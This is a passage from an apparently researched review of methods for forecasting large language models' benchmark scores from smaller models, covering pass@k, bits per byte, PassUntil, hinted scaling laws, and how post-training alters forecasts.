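| 0.1% | 0.1% | 8.7% | 78% |
| 1% | 1% | 43% | 93% |
| 10% | 10% | 80% | 98% |

On a benchmark of 128 problems, the two weakest models differ by about a tenth of a problem at k = 1 and by 10 problems at k = 100. The two strongest differ by 48 problems at k = 100 and by about six at k = 10,000.

Models' scores can be far apart without following a predictable curve, so the advantage of a moderate k is a hypothesis. The Pythia backtests support only part of it. The relative error was higher at k = 10,000 than at k = 100, as expected, but it was about the same at k = 1 as at k = 100.

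One possible reason is that the researchers made at least 16,384 attempts at each problem, enough to measure even a very low pass@1 quite precisely. With only a few attempts, an evaluator would see mostly zeros. The equal relative errors may also hide an advantage for k = 100. An error of 10% changes a pass rate of 2% by a factor of about 1.5, but a pass rate of 50% by a factor of only 1.07.

*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) gives an indirect test of which k makes forecasts reliable. It examines how well small models predict the results of large ones on 30 benchmarks. It defines signal as the gap between the best and worst models' scores, divided by the average score, and noise as the standard deviation of one model's score over its last few training checkpoints, also divided by the average.

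They then tested how often small models correctly ranked pairs of training datasets. Using models of several sizes trained on each of 25 datasets, they checked whether the better dataset in each pair for a small model was also better for a model with 1 billion parameters. The share of correct rankings had a correlation of 0.79 with the signal-to-noise ratio. Neither signal nor noise alone predicted that share well.

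Ordinary scores on mathematics and code had low ratios, because small models rarely solve the problems. The researchers compared these scores with bits per byte, which measures how improbable the correct answer is under the model, divided by the answer's length in bytes. Like GoldProb, it requires no sampling. The table gives the results of using models with 150 million parameters to predict rankings at 1 billion, and models with up to 1 billion parameters to predict the performance of a model with 13 billion.

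| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise, score | Signal-to-noise, bits per byte | Correct rankings, score | Correct rankings, bits per byte | Forecast error, score | Forecast error, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46% | 77% | 38.6% | 5.9% |
| Minerva MATH | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51% | 90% | 11.9% | 1.9% |
| MBPP | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68% | 95% | 23.6% | 1.0% |
| HumanEval | 6.1 | 25.1 | 74% | 96% | 9.2% | 7.9% |

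Ranking datasets by the small models' GSM8K scores was no better than chance. This supports the claim that near-zero scores contain little usable information, but Heineman and colleagues didn't vary k, so we can't tell from their results whether raising it would help as much as switching to bits per byte. Their formula also applies the same measure to the small and large models, so some of the improvement may come from bits per byte being easier to predict than a score. A developer who wants to know how many problems the large model will solve would still need a way to convert bits per byte into a score. On SQuAD, a reading test, however, switching to bits per byte raised the forecast error from 7.6% to 27.8%.

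Krajewski and colleagues leave out any run that scores less than five points above chance, because scores at the bottom of the scale are noisy. This rule would keep one of the four invented models at k = 1, three at k = 100 and all four at k = 10,000. With a low k, a developer may therefore have to fit the law to models closer to the target, which cost more to train.

Their test on HumanEval is more relevant to choosing k. They fitted the joint law for compute and k to data with k up to 32 and less than 6 × 10^21 training operations, then predicted the remaining data. The average error was 2.8 points, or 7.9% of the true score, compared with 1.1 points and 6.3% on the fitted data. They reported only an average over all held-out values of k, so the result doesn't show which k gives the best forecasts.

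An evaluator can also avoid very low and very high scores by choosing different problems. OpenAI's GPT-4 forecast used a subset of HumanEval, and Roberts and colleagues chose tasks simple enough for their small models. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest studying which ways of selecting or grouping problems improve forecasts.

Heineman and colleagues tested this kind of selection on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. The 16 subjects with the highest signal-to-noise ratios ranked datasets correctly 2.6 percentage points more often than the full test did. Selection can also remove faulty questions. Of the 20 subjects in which at least 5% of the questions had errors, ten were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. But a forecast based on selected problems applies only to those problems, and a developer who selects them using the same models that test the forecast will probably overestimate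 its accuracy.

### Noise in the target

In the Pythia backtest, the forecasts at every cap are for the same checkpoint. If that checkpoint happened to score unusually high or low, all the forecasts would share the resulting error. Raising the cap would not remove this error, and one checkpoint is not enough to measure its size.

Heineman and colleagues studied this source of error in the last 30 checkpoints of a 13-billion-parameter model, each 1,000 training steps apart. They argue that the variation between these checkpoints limits how accurate a forecast can be, except by luck. Across the 30 benchmarks, this variation correlated at 0.65 with the forecast error. On four benchmarks, the errors were all about 2% to 3%, but the variation between checkpoints differed considerably. The error is more informative where that variation is low, since chance is less likely to explain it.

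Averaging each model's score over several late checkpoints reduces this noise. When the researchers averaged the bits-per-byte scores of the small models used in the fit, the forecast error fell on 20 of the 30 benchmarks. On GSM8K it fell from 7.5% to 3.9%, but on HumanEval it rose from 7.7% to 8.9%. The method requires more evaluation but no extra training if the developer has kept the checkpoints.

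### What the attempts cost

The Pythia paper's calculation of processor time for its GSM8K attempts is off by a factor of ten. The corrected total is about 8,100 processor-hours. The 500 million attempts the paper reports would have taken about 14,000 processor-hours if they had the same mix of model sizes. The paper's timings imply another 8,700 processor-hours for MATH at 32,000 attempts per problem.

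Small models were less of a bargain than their size suggests. The 12-billion-parameter model has more than 800 times as many parameters as the smallest model, but each GSM8K attempt took only nine times as long:

| Parameters | Seconds for 128 attempts | Hours for 32,000 attempts at each of 128 problems |
|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 4 | 36 |
| 1 billion | 9 | 80 |
| 6.9 billion | 25 | 222 |
| 12 billion | 36 | 320 |

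These times are for one checkpoint, and the study used eight of each size. The two largest sizes account for more than half of the estimated total.

Most of that time is needed only for a very large k. Estimating the target's pass@100 from 400 attempts per problem would take about four hours instead of 320. Weak models need many attempts even when k is small, because they rarely succeed. If a model's average p is 0.01%, it takes about a million attempts to collect 100 successes, which is enough to estimate its pass@1 to within roughly 10%. That is about 7,800 attempts at each of 128 problems, or nine hours for the smallest Pythia model.

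### One old family and one target

The Pythia results come from one family of models released in 2023, with one target and 128 problems from each benchmark. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, warn that apparently harmless changes to an experiment can completely alter how task scores grow with scale. The 100-fold and 30-fold limits may therefore differ for another family, or for the same models with a different prompt.

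None of the Pythia models is a reasoning model. Developers train reasoning models further with reinforcement learning, which changes p on many problems without changing the pretraining compute. Two models with the same pretraining compute can therefore have quite different pass@k curves, but a law based on that compute alone would predict the same score for both.

Researchers could run a broader test using only the attempts already collected. They could forecast the last checkpoint of each larger model size in turn, fitting the laws only to checkpoints trained with less compute, and repeat this for many values of k. For each k, they could report the error in percentage points, the ratio of forecast to true pass rates, and the improvement over a naive forecast. Resampling whole problems would show whether the differences between values of k are larger than chance would produce. If a moderate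 k works best because it keeps scores away from 0% and 100%, the best k should be lower for stronger targets.

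## Using many attempts on small models to forecast a large model's single-attempt score

If small models solve nothing with one attempt per problem, their scores are not useful for forecasting a larger model's pass@1. With thousands of attempts per problem, a developer can measure success rates of one in a thousand or lower and see whether they grow with model size.

In *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026), van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues measured such rates for the Qwen2.5 family of open models on the 60 problems of AIME 2025 and 2026. The two smallest models made 4,096 attempts at each problem, and the others made 128.

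| Parameters | Average p | Problems solved, on average, with one attempt at each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.18% | 0.1 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.67% | 0.4 |
| 3 billion | 3.3% | 2.0 |
| 7 billion | 7.7% | 4.6 |
| 14 billion | 11.5% | 6.9 |
| 32 billion | 13.3% | 8.0 |

With one attempt per problem, the two smallest models would probably both score zero. Ten attempts per problem are also too few, because the smallest model would succeed only about once in 600 attempts in total. When the researchers fitted a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%) to these two models' scores from ten attempts per problem, it forecast nearly 100% for the largest model. A sigmoid fitted to the more precise rates in the table forecasts 22%, much closer to the measured 13%.

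An evaluator can use extra attempts in a forecast in two ways. The first is to measure each small model's p precisely and fit a law for k = 1. The second is to calculate pass@k for many values of k, fit one formula to all of them, and use it to forecast the score at k = 1.

### How OpenAI forecast GPT-4's results

OpenAI took the first approach. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes forecasts for HumanEval that the company registered before GPT-4's training had finished. They came from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute and used the law

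−average of log(p) = α × C^(−k).

Here k is the fitted exponent, not a number of attempts, and α is a constant multiplier. The law describes success on a single attempt.

An observed success rate of zero on any problem would make the left side infinite, so OpenAI restricted the law to problems that every model in the fit solved at least once within a large, undisclosed number of attempts. It excluded the 15 hardest HumanEval problems and divided the other 149 into six groups by how well the smaller models did on them. The published graph covers the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. Forecasts for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest one.

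Requiring at least one success can make weak models look better than they are. Suppose a model makes n attempts at a problem and has a 1/n chance of solving it each time. It has about a 63% chance of at least one success, and in those cases its observed success rate averages about 1.6 times the true one. Strong models get almost no such boost, so improvement with compute looks slower than it is. Without the number of attempts, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much this affected the GPT-4 forecast.

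### The average of the logs and the log of the average

OpenAI averaged the logarithms of p, as Roberts and colleagues did, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues took the logarithm of the average. The order makes a large difference, as these pairs of problems show:

| The two values of p | Average of −log(p) | −log of the average p | pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.01 | 2.36 | 0.79 | 45.5% |
| 0.9 and 0.02 | 2.01 | 0.78 | 46% |
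| about 0.095 each | 2.36 | 2.36 | 9.5% |

Doubling p on the hard problem, from 0.01 to 0.02, changes the average of the logs by 0.35 but the log of the average by only 0.01. OpenAI's measure can therefore show progress on hard problems long before the benchmark score changes much.

The disadvantage is that the average of the logs doesn't determine the score. The first and last rows have the same average, but their pass@1 scores are 45.5% and 9.5%. An accurate forecast of 2.36 guarantees only that pass@1 is at least e^(−2.36), or about 9.5%. To predict the score, a developer needs a forecast for each problem or a law for the average p.

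### Sampling until an answer passes

The first detailed public test of this approach came from Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*. Their method, PassUntil, has four steps:

1. Sample one answer at a time from a small model and check it immediately.
2. Stop after r successes, where r is usually 1 or 2, or at a limit of 10,000 attempts on HumanEval and 100,000 on other tasks.
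3. Estimate p as r/K, where K is the number of attempts made.
4. Repeat for several model sizes, fit a law, and use it to predict a larger model's p.

The model makes few attempts on easy problems and many on hard ones. However, because sampling stops on a success, r/K (successes divided by attempts) overestimates the success rate p on average. If p is 0.001, stopping at the first success gives an average estimate of 0.0069, almost seven times the true value. Stopping at the second gives about 0.002. For r of at least 2, (r − 1)/(K − 1) would be unbiased.

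The bias may not have affected every result. Hu and colleagues list success rates for two HumanEval problems, and every rate is a whole multiple of 1/1,600. This suggests that they used a fixed 1,600 attempts per problem, which would make the observed rate unbiased.

| Parameters | Harder problem | Easier problem |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 billion | 0 | 0.4% |
| 0.1 billion | 0 | 5.1% |
| 0.2 billion | 0 | 35% |
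| 0.5 billion | 0.06% | 36% |
| 0.9 billion | 0.19% | 57% |
| 1.5 billion | 0.81% | 80% |

The harder problem starts to improve when the easier one has already risen much of the way to 100%. A single law fitted to the average would mostly reflect the easier problem, so Hu and colleagues also fitted a separate law to each problem.

Their law has the form p = exp(−c × N^(−α)), where N is the number of parameters. They derived it from the scaling law for loss. The probability of writing a particular answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so −log(p) is the sum of the tokens' losses. If each token's loss falls towards zero as the same power of N, the sum does too. The derivation assumes that one correct answer is much more likely than all the other correct answers, which is doubtful for programs that can be written in many ways.

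### How accurate the forecasts were

The researchers trained two series of models with 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters, one on code and the other on a mixture of code and text. They fitted their laws to the six smaller sizes in each series and used them to predict the largest model's score. They tested the models on HumanEval, 47 questions about dates, and 41 questions about naming films from emoji descriptions.

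| Task | Training data | Measured p | Forecast, one law per task | Forecast, one law per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Code | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval | Code and text | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Dates | Code and text | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji films | Code and text | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The forecasts missed by 9% to 21% of the true value when Hu and colleagues fitted one law per task. When they fitted one per problem, three of the four misses were below 3%, but the fourth was 19%. The per-problem method also used extra data. For problems with too few successes to fit a law, they predicted the large model's loss on the reference answer and converted that into a success rate.

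The paper's best-known result is a relative error of 0.05%, or 0.003 percentage points, for the first row of the table. If the largest model made 1,600 attempts per problem, chance alone could shift its measured score by up to about 0.05 points (one standard error), so the close match was partly luck.

The forecasts also extrapolated over only a small increase in training compute. The largest model used about 2.5 times as much as the next largest, whereas OpenAI's forecast covered a factor of at least a thousand. Still, success rates of a fraction of a percent followed a usable trend.

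### Whether abilities appear suddenly

Researchers call an ability emergent if small models lack it, larger models have it, and a trend fitted to the small models would not have predicted it. The emoji task was a standard example because scores stayed at zero as models grew, then jumped. Hu and colleagues found that the chance of solving this task in a single attempt had in fact risen steadily with model size, starting from values that ordinary testing could not distinguish from zero.

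Other abilities still grew faster than the law predicts. On five of eight tasks with deliberately strange patterns, such as copying dates into an unusual format, log(−log p) bent downwards when plotted against log N, meaning that improvement sped up as models got larger. Each task had only 20 questions, so the exact shapes of the curves are uncertain.

Hu and colleagues prove that requiring several steps to all succeed, a popular explanation for sudden jumps, would bend the curve the other way if each step follows the law. The whole task's −log(p) is the sum of the values for its steps. Steps that improve quickly soon contribute little to the sum, so the step that improves most slowly limits further progress.

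They suggest instead that a model may contain several mechanisms for solving a task and that the best one determines its success. Suppose one mechanism gives −log(p) = 8 × N^(−0.1) and another gives 40 × N^(−0.5), where N is the model's size relative to the smallest model. The first works better until about N = 56. A forecaster with models up to N = 50 would see only the first mechanism and predict a success rate of 1.8% at N = 1,000, but the second would give 28%. A law with two mechanisms fitted the measured curves better than the ordinary law, though the researchers describe their evidence for this explanation as superficial.

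Chance in training also affects when a model gains an ability. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) compared ten training runs, each with different random starting values, at each of several Pythia sizes. The same ability appeared at different points in different runs, and in some runs of the smaller models it never appeared. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, conclude that smoother measures remove some apparent jumps but leave others, including this difference between runs. With more attempts, we can estimate one model's p precisely, but we can't tell what another training run would have produced.

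### Treating extra attempts as a hint

The second approach uses pass@k itself. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem and colleagues make a benchmark easier by adjustable amounts, so that even weak models score above zero. They call the amount of help H, with H = 0 for the original benchmark. In their main experiments, the help is one of three things:

- **Truncation** gives the model the first part of a worked solution.
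- **Masking** gives it the solution with some of the words hidden.
- **Logit mixing** combines its token scores with those of a stronger model while it writes.

They then fit one law to all the small models at all levels of help:

score = max(F, L + (A − L) × σ(β₁S + β₂H + β₃)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

S is the logarithm of the model's training compute or number of parameters. A is the highest score the law can predict, and L and F mean that predicted scores can stay flat near zero until the models are capable enough. The forecast for a larger model is the law's value at that model's S and at H = 0.

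Pass@k fits into this scheme if H = log₂(k). One attempt is H = 0, and each doubling of the attempts adds 1 to H, so 1,024 attempts correspond to H = 10. The forecast at H = 0 predicts the large model's pass@1.

The researchers tested the scheme on GSM8K with Delphi, a series of models trained with 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 operations. They also tested four families of finished models on AIME and on 176 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult general test. Their main method, which averages the forecasts from truncation and masking, beat a sigmoid fitted to the unaided scores in 17 of 19 tests on the largest model in a family. It cut the median error from 21 percentage points to 4.3. These tests cover only cases in which some of a family's models scored zero unaided and others didn't, so the gain would probably be smaller where every small model already scores well.

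Logit mixing did best on Delphi. Using models trained with at most 10^20 operations, it forecast the 25.9% score of the model trained with 10^23 operations to within 3 points. The ordinary sigmoid's forecast was 13 points too low, and still 12 points too low when the fit included models trained with up to 10^22 operations.

The law also fit the pass@k results well. Its pass@1 forecasts were generally better than the ordinary sigmoid's but worse than the main method's. The researchers show this in graphs but give no average error for pass@k.

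Krajewski and colleagues could have made the same kind of forecast with their joint law for compute and k, because its log k terms are zero at k = 1. Their simpler law, fitted only to single attempts, missed by 1.7 points on average on HumanEval, where even their smaller models had usable scores. They didn't report the joint law's error at k = 1 separately, so it is unclear whether data from higher k would have improved that forecast.

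### Why a partial solution can be more informative

Making a benchmark easier doesn't always help with forecasting. Suppose that, with probability H, the evaluator replaces a model's answer with the correct one. A model with an unaided score of a then scores H + (1 − H) × a. Models that score zero unaided all score H, so their aided scores can't be used to tell which is closer to solving the problems. Van Adrichem and colleagues prove that the same holds for any help that makes the aided score a fixed function of the unaided one.

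For a given k, a problem's pass@k depends only on p, the probability that a single attempt solves it. When k × p is small on every problem, the benchmark's pass@k is roughly k times its pass@1. An evaluator who already knew each problem's p exactly would learn nothing more by calculating pass@k. Many attempts help in practice because they give more precise estimates of small values of p and show how those values vary between problems.

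Showing a model part of the solution instead tests whether it can finish an argument that it couldn't have started. Two models with p near zero can differ greatly in this ability, and one attempt may be enough to show the difference. Without help, Delphi models stayed near zero on GSM8K up to 10^22 operations. With half of the solution's words visible, every model from 9 × 10^18 operations upwards scored above 7%. A model with a p of 0.0001 on every problem would need about 730 attempts at each to reach a pass@k of 7%.

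The shape of the law may also put pass@k at a disadvantage. With H = log₂(k), a sigmoid that runs from 0 to 1 and has β₂ = log 2 (about 0.69) simplifies to k/(k + B), where B is a constant for each model. This is exactly the pass@k curve when p follows Beta(1, B), and its failure rate eventually falls in proportion to 1/k. On MATH, the Pythia models' fitted exponents were only 0.19 to 0.37, so their failure rates fell more slowly. A smaller β₂ would match this slower fall at high k, but the curve would then drop too little as k decreases to 1 and overestimate the small models' pass@1. The adjustable floor and ceiling can correct only part of this mismatch.

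The researchers tried forecasting a smoother quantity, Delphi's bits per byte on the worked solutions, and converting it into a GSM8K score, but this didn't solve the problem either. When they fitted the conversion only to the small models, the error was 16 to 24 points because those models all scored near zero. Adding stronger models from outside the series fixed the conversion, but small errors in the forecast bits per byte still caused large errors in the score.

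### Lucky guesses and falling success rates

Lucky guesses can account for most of the tiny success rates on which these forecasts depend. On AIME, random guessing succeeds about 0.1% of the time. Five of the weakest models that van Adrichem and colleagues tested on AIME had success rates between 0.09% and 0.11%, which suggests that they were mostly guessing. The smallest Qwen2.5 model succeeded 0.18% of the time, so more than half of its successes may have been lucky guesses. Subtracting 0.1 percentage points from the rates of the two smallest Qwen2.5 models to correct for guessing raises the sigmoid's forecast for the largest from 22% to about 60%.

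Hu and colleagues removed 9 of their original 50 emoji questions because the film titles were common words, such as "it". Large models did no better than small ones on those questions. The researchers recommend PassUntil only for tasks that can't be solved by random guessing, which rules out multiple-choice tests.

A model's success rate can also fall as models grow. OpenAI noted that performance on an individual HumanEval problem may get worse with scale, and one of the eight pattern tasks that Hu and colleagues used showed a similar decline. Neither group's law allows for this, because in both, −log(p) can only fall as compute or size increases, which means the success rate p can only rise. Assuming that a decline will continue is also risky. On a test called Hindsight Neglect, earlier models did worse as they grew, but OpenAI found that GPT-4 reversed the trend.

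On Humanity's Last Exam, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model had a success rate of 2.43%, reliably lower than the 1.5-billion-parameter model's 2.62%. More attempts would make both figures more precise but would not produce a useful trend.

Differences between training runs also affect forecast accuracy. The Delphi forecasts with logit mixing had an average error of 3.3 points when the researchers averaged several training runs at nearly every compute budget, and 10.2 points when they used a single run at each budget.

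### Training after pretraining

Developers usually fine-tune a base model on worked examples and then apply reinforcement learning, which can change pass@1 and high-k scores by very different amounts. A forecast based on small base models predicts the score of a large base model, and it applies to the finished product only if later training has a similar effect at every model size.

A model's pass@1 after supervised fine-tuning can be a poor predictor of its performance after reinforcement learning. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters in these two stages. In one set of runs with Llama 3, pass@1 after fine-tuning explained only 43% of the variation in pass@1 after reinforcement learning. Pass@k at a large k and the loss on held-out worked examples were better predictors, explaining up to 50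 percentage points more of the variation. This makes sense because reinforcement learning can reinforce a correct solution only if the model produces one in at least some of its attempts.

Two other results support this. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that checkpoints with a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally had a higher pass@k after it. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that, across 36 fine-tuned models, pretraining loss fitted pass@k better when k was larger. If later training will turn occasional successes into reliable ones, a small model's score at high k may therefore be a better basis for a forecast than its single-attempt score.

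The conversion isn't uniform, though. In *AuXSpec* (2026), a model that writes formal program specifications scored higher than its starting model at every k after reinforcement learning, with 96.3% against 85.7% at k = 256. The trained models in Yue and colleagues' study had fallen behind their starting models by that point. Whether rankings hold across k also depends on the benchmark. Van Adrichem and colleagues ranked seven weak finished models on AIME and found the same order at every k from 1 to 50. For a similar set on Humanity's Last Exam, the ranking at k = 50 was almost unrelated to the ranking at k = 1, with a correlation of 0.05.

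For agents, even a very large k may not be enough. Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) report in *Before They Can Solve* that base models usually score zero on agentic coding tasks however many attempts they make, because they can't reliably operate the tools. They therefore started ten base models partway through a successful run by a stronger model, just before the step that made the tests pass, and let each one try to finish the task 16 times. Pass@16 ranked the ten models almost exactly as their finished versions ranked on SWE-bench Verified with one attempt, with a rank correlation of 0.988. Their HumanEval scores had a correlation of −0.39 with the same results. The test predicts which base model will do best after further training, but it doesn't forecast the score that model will reach.
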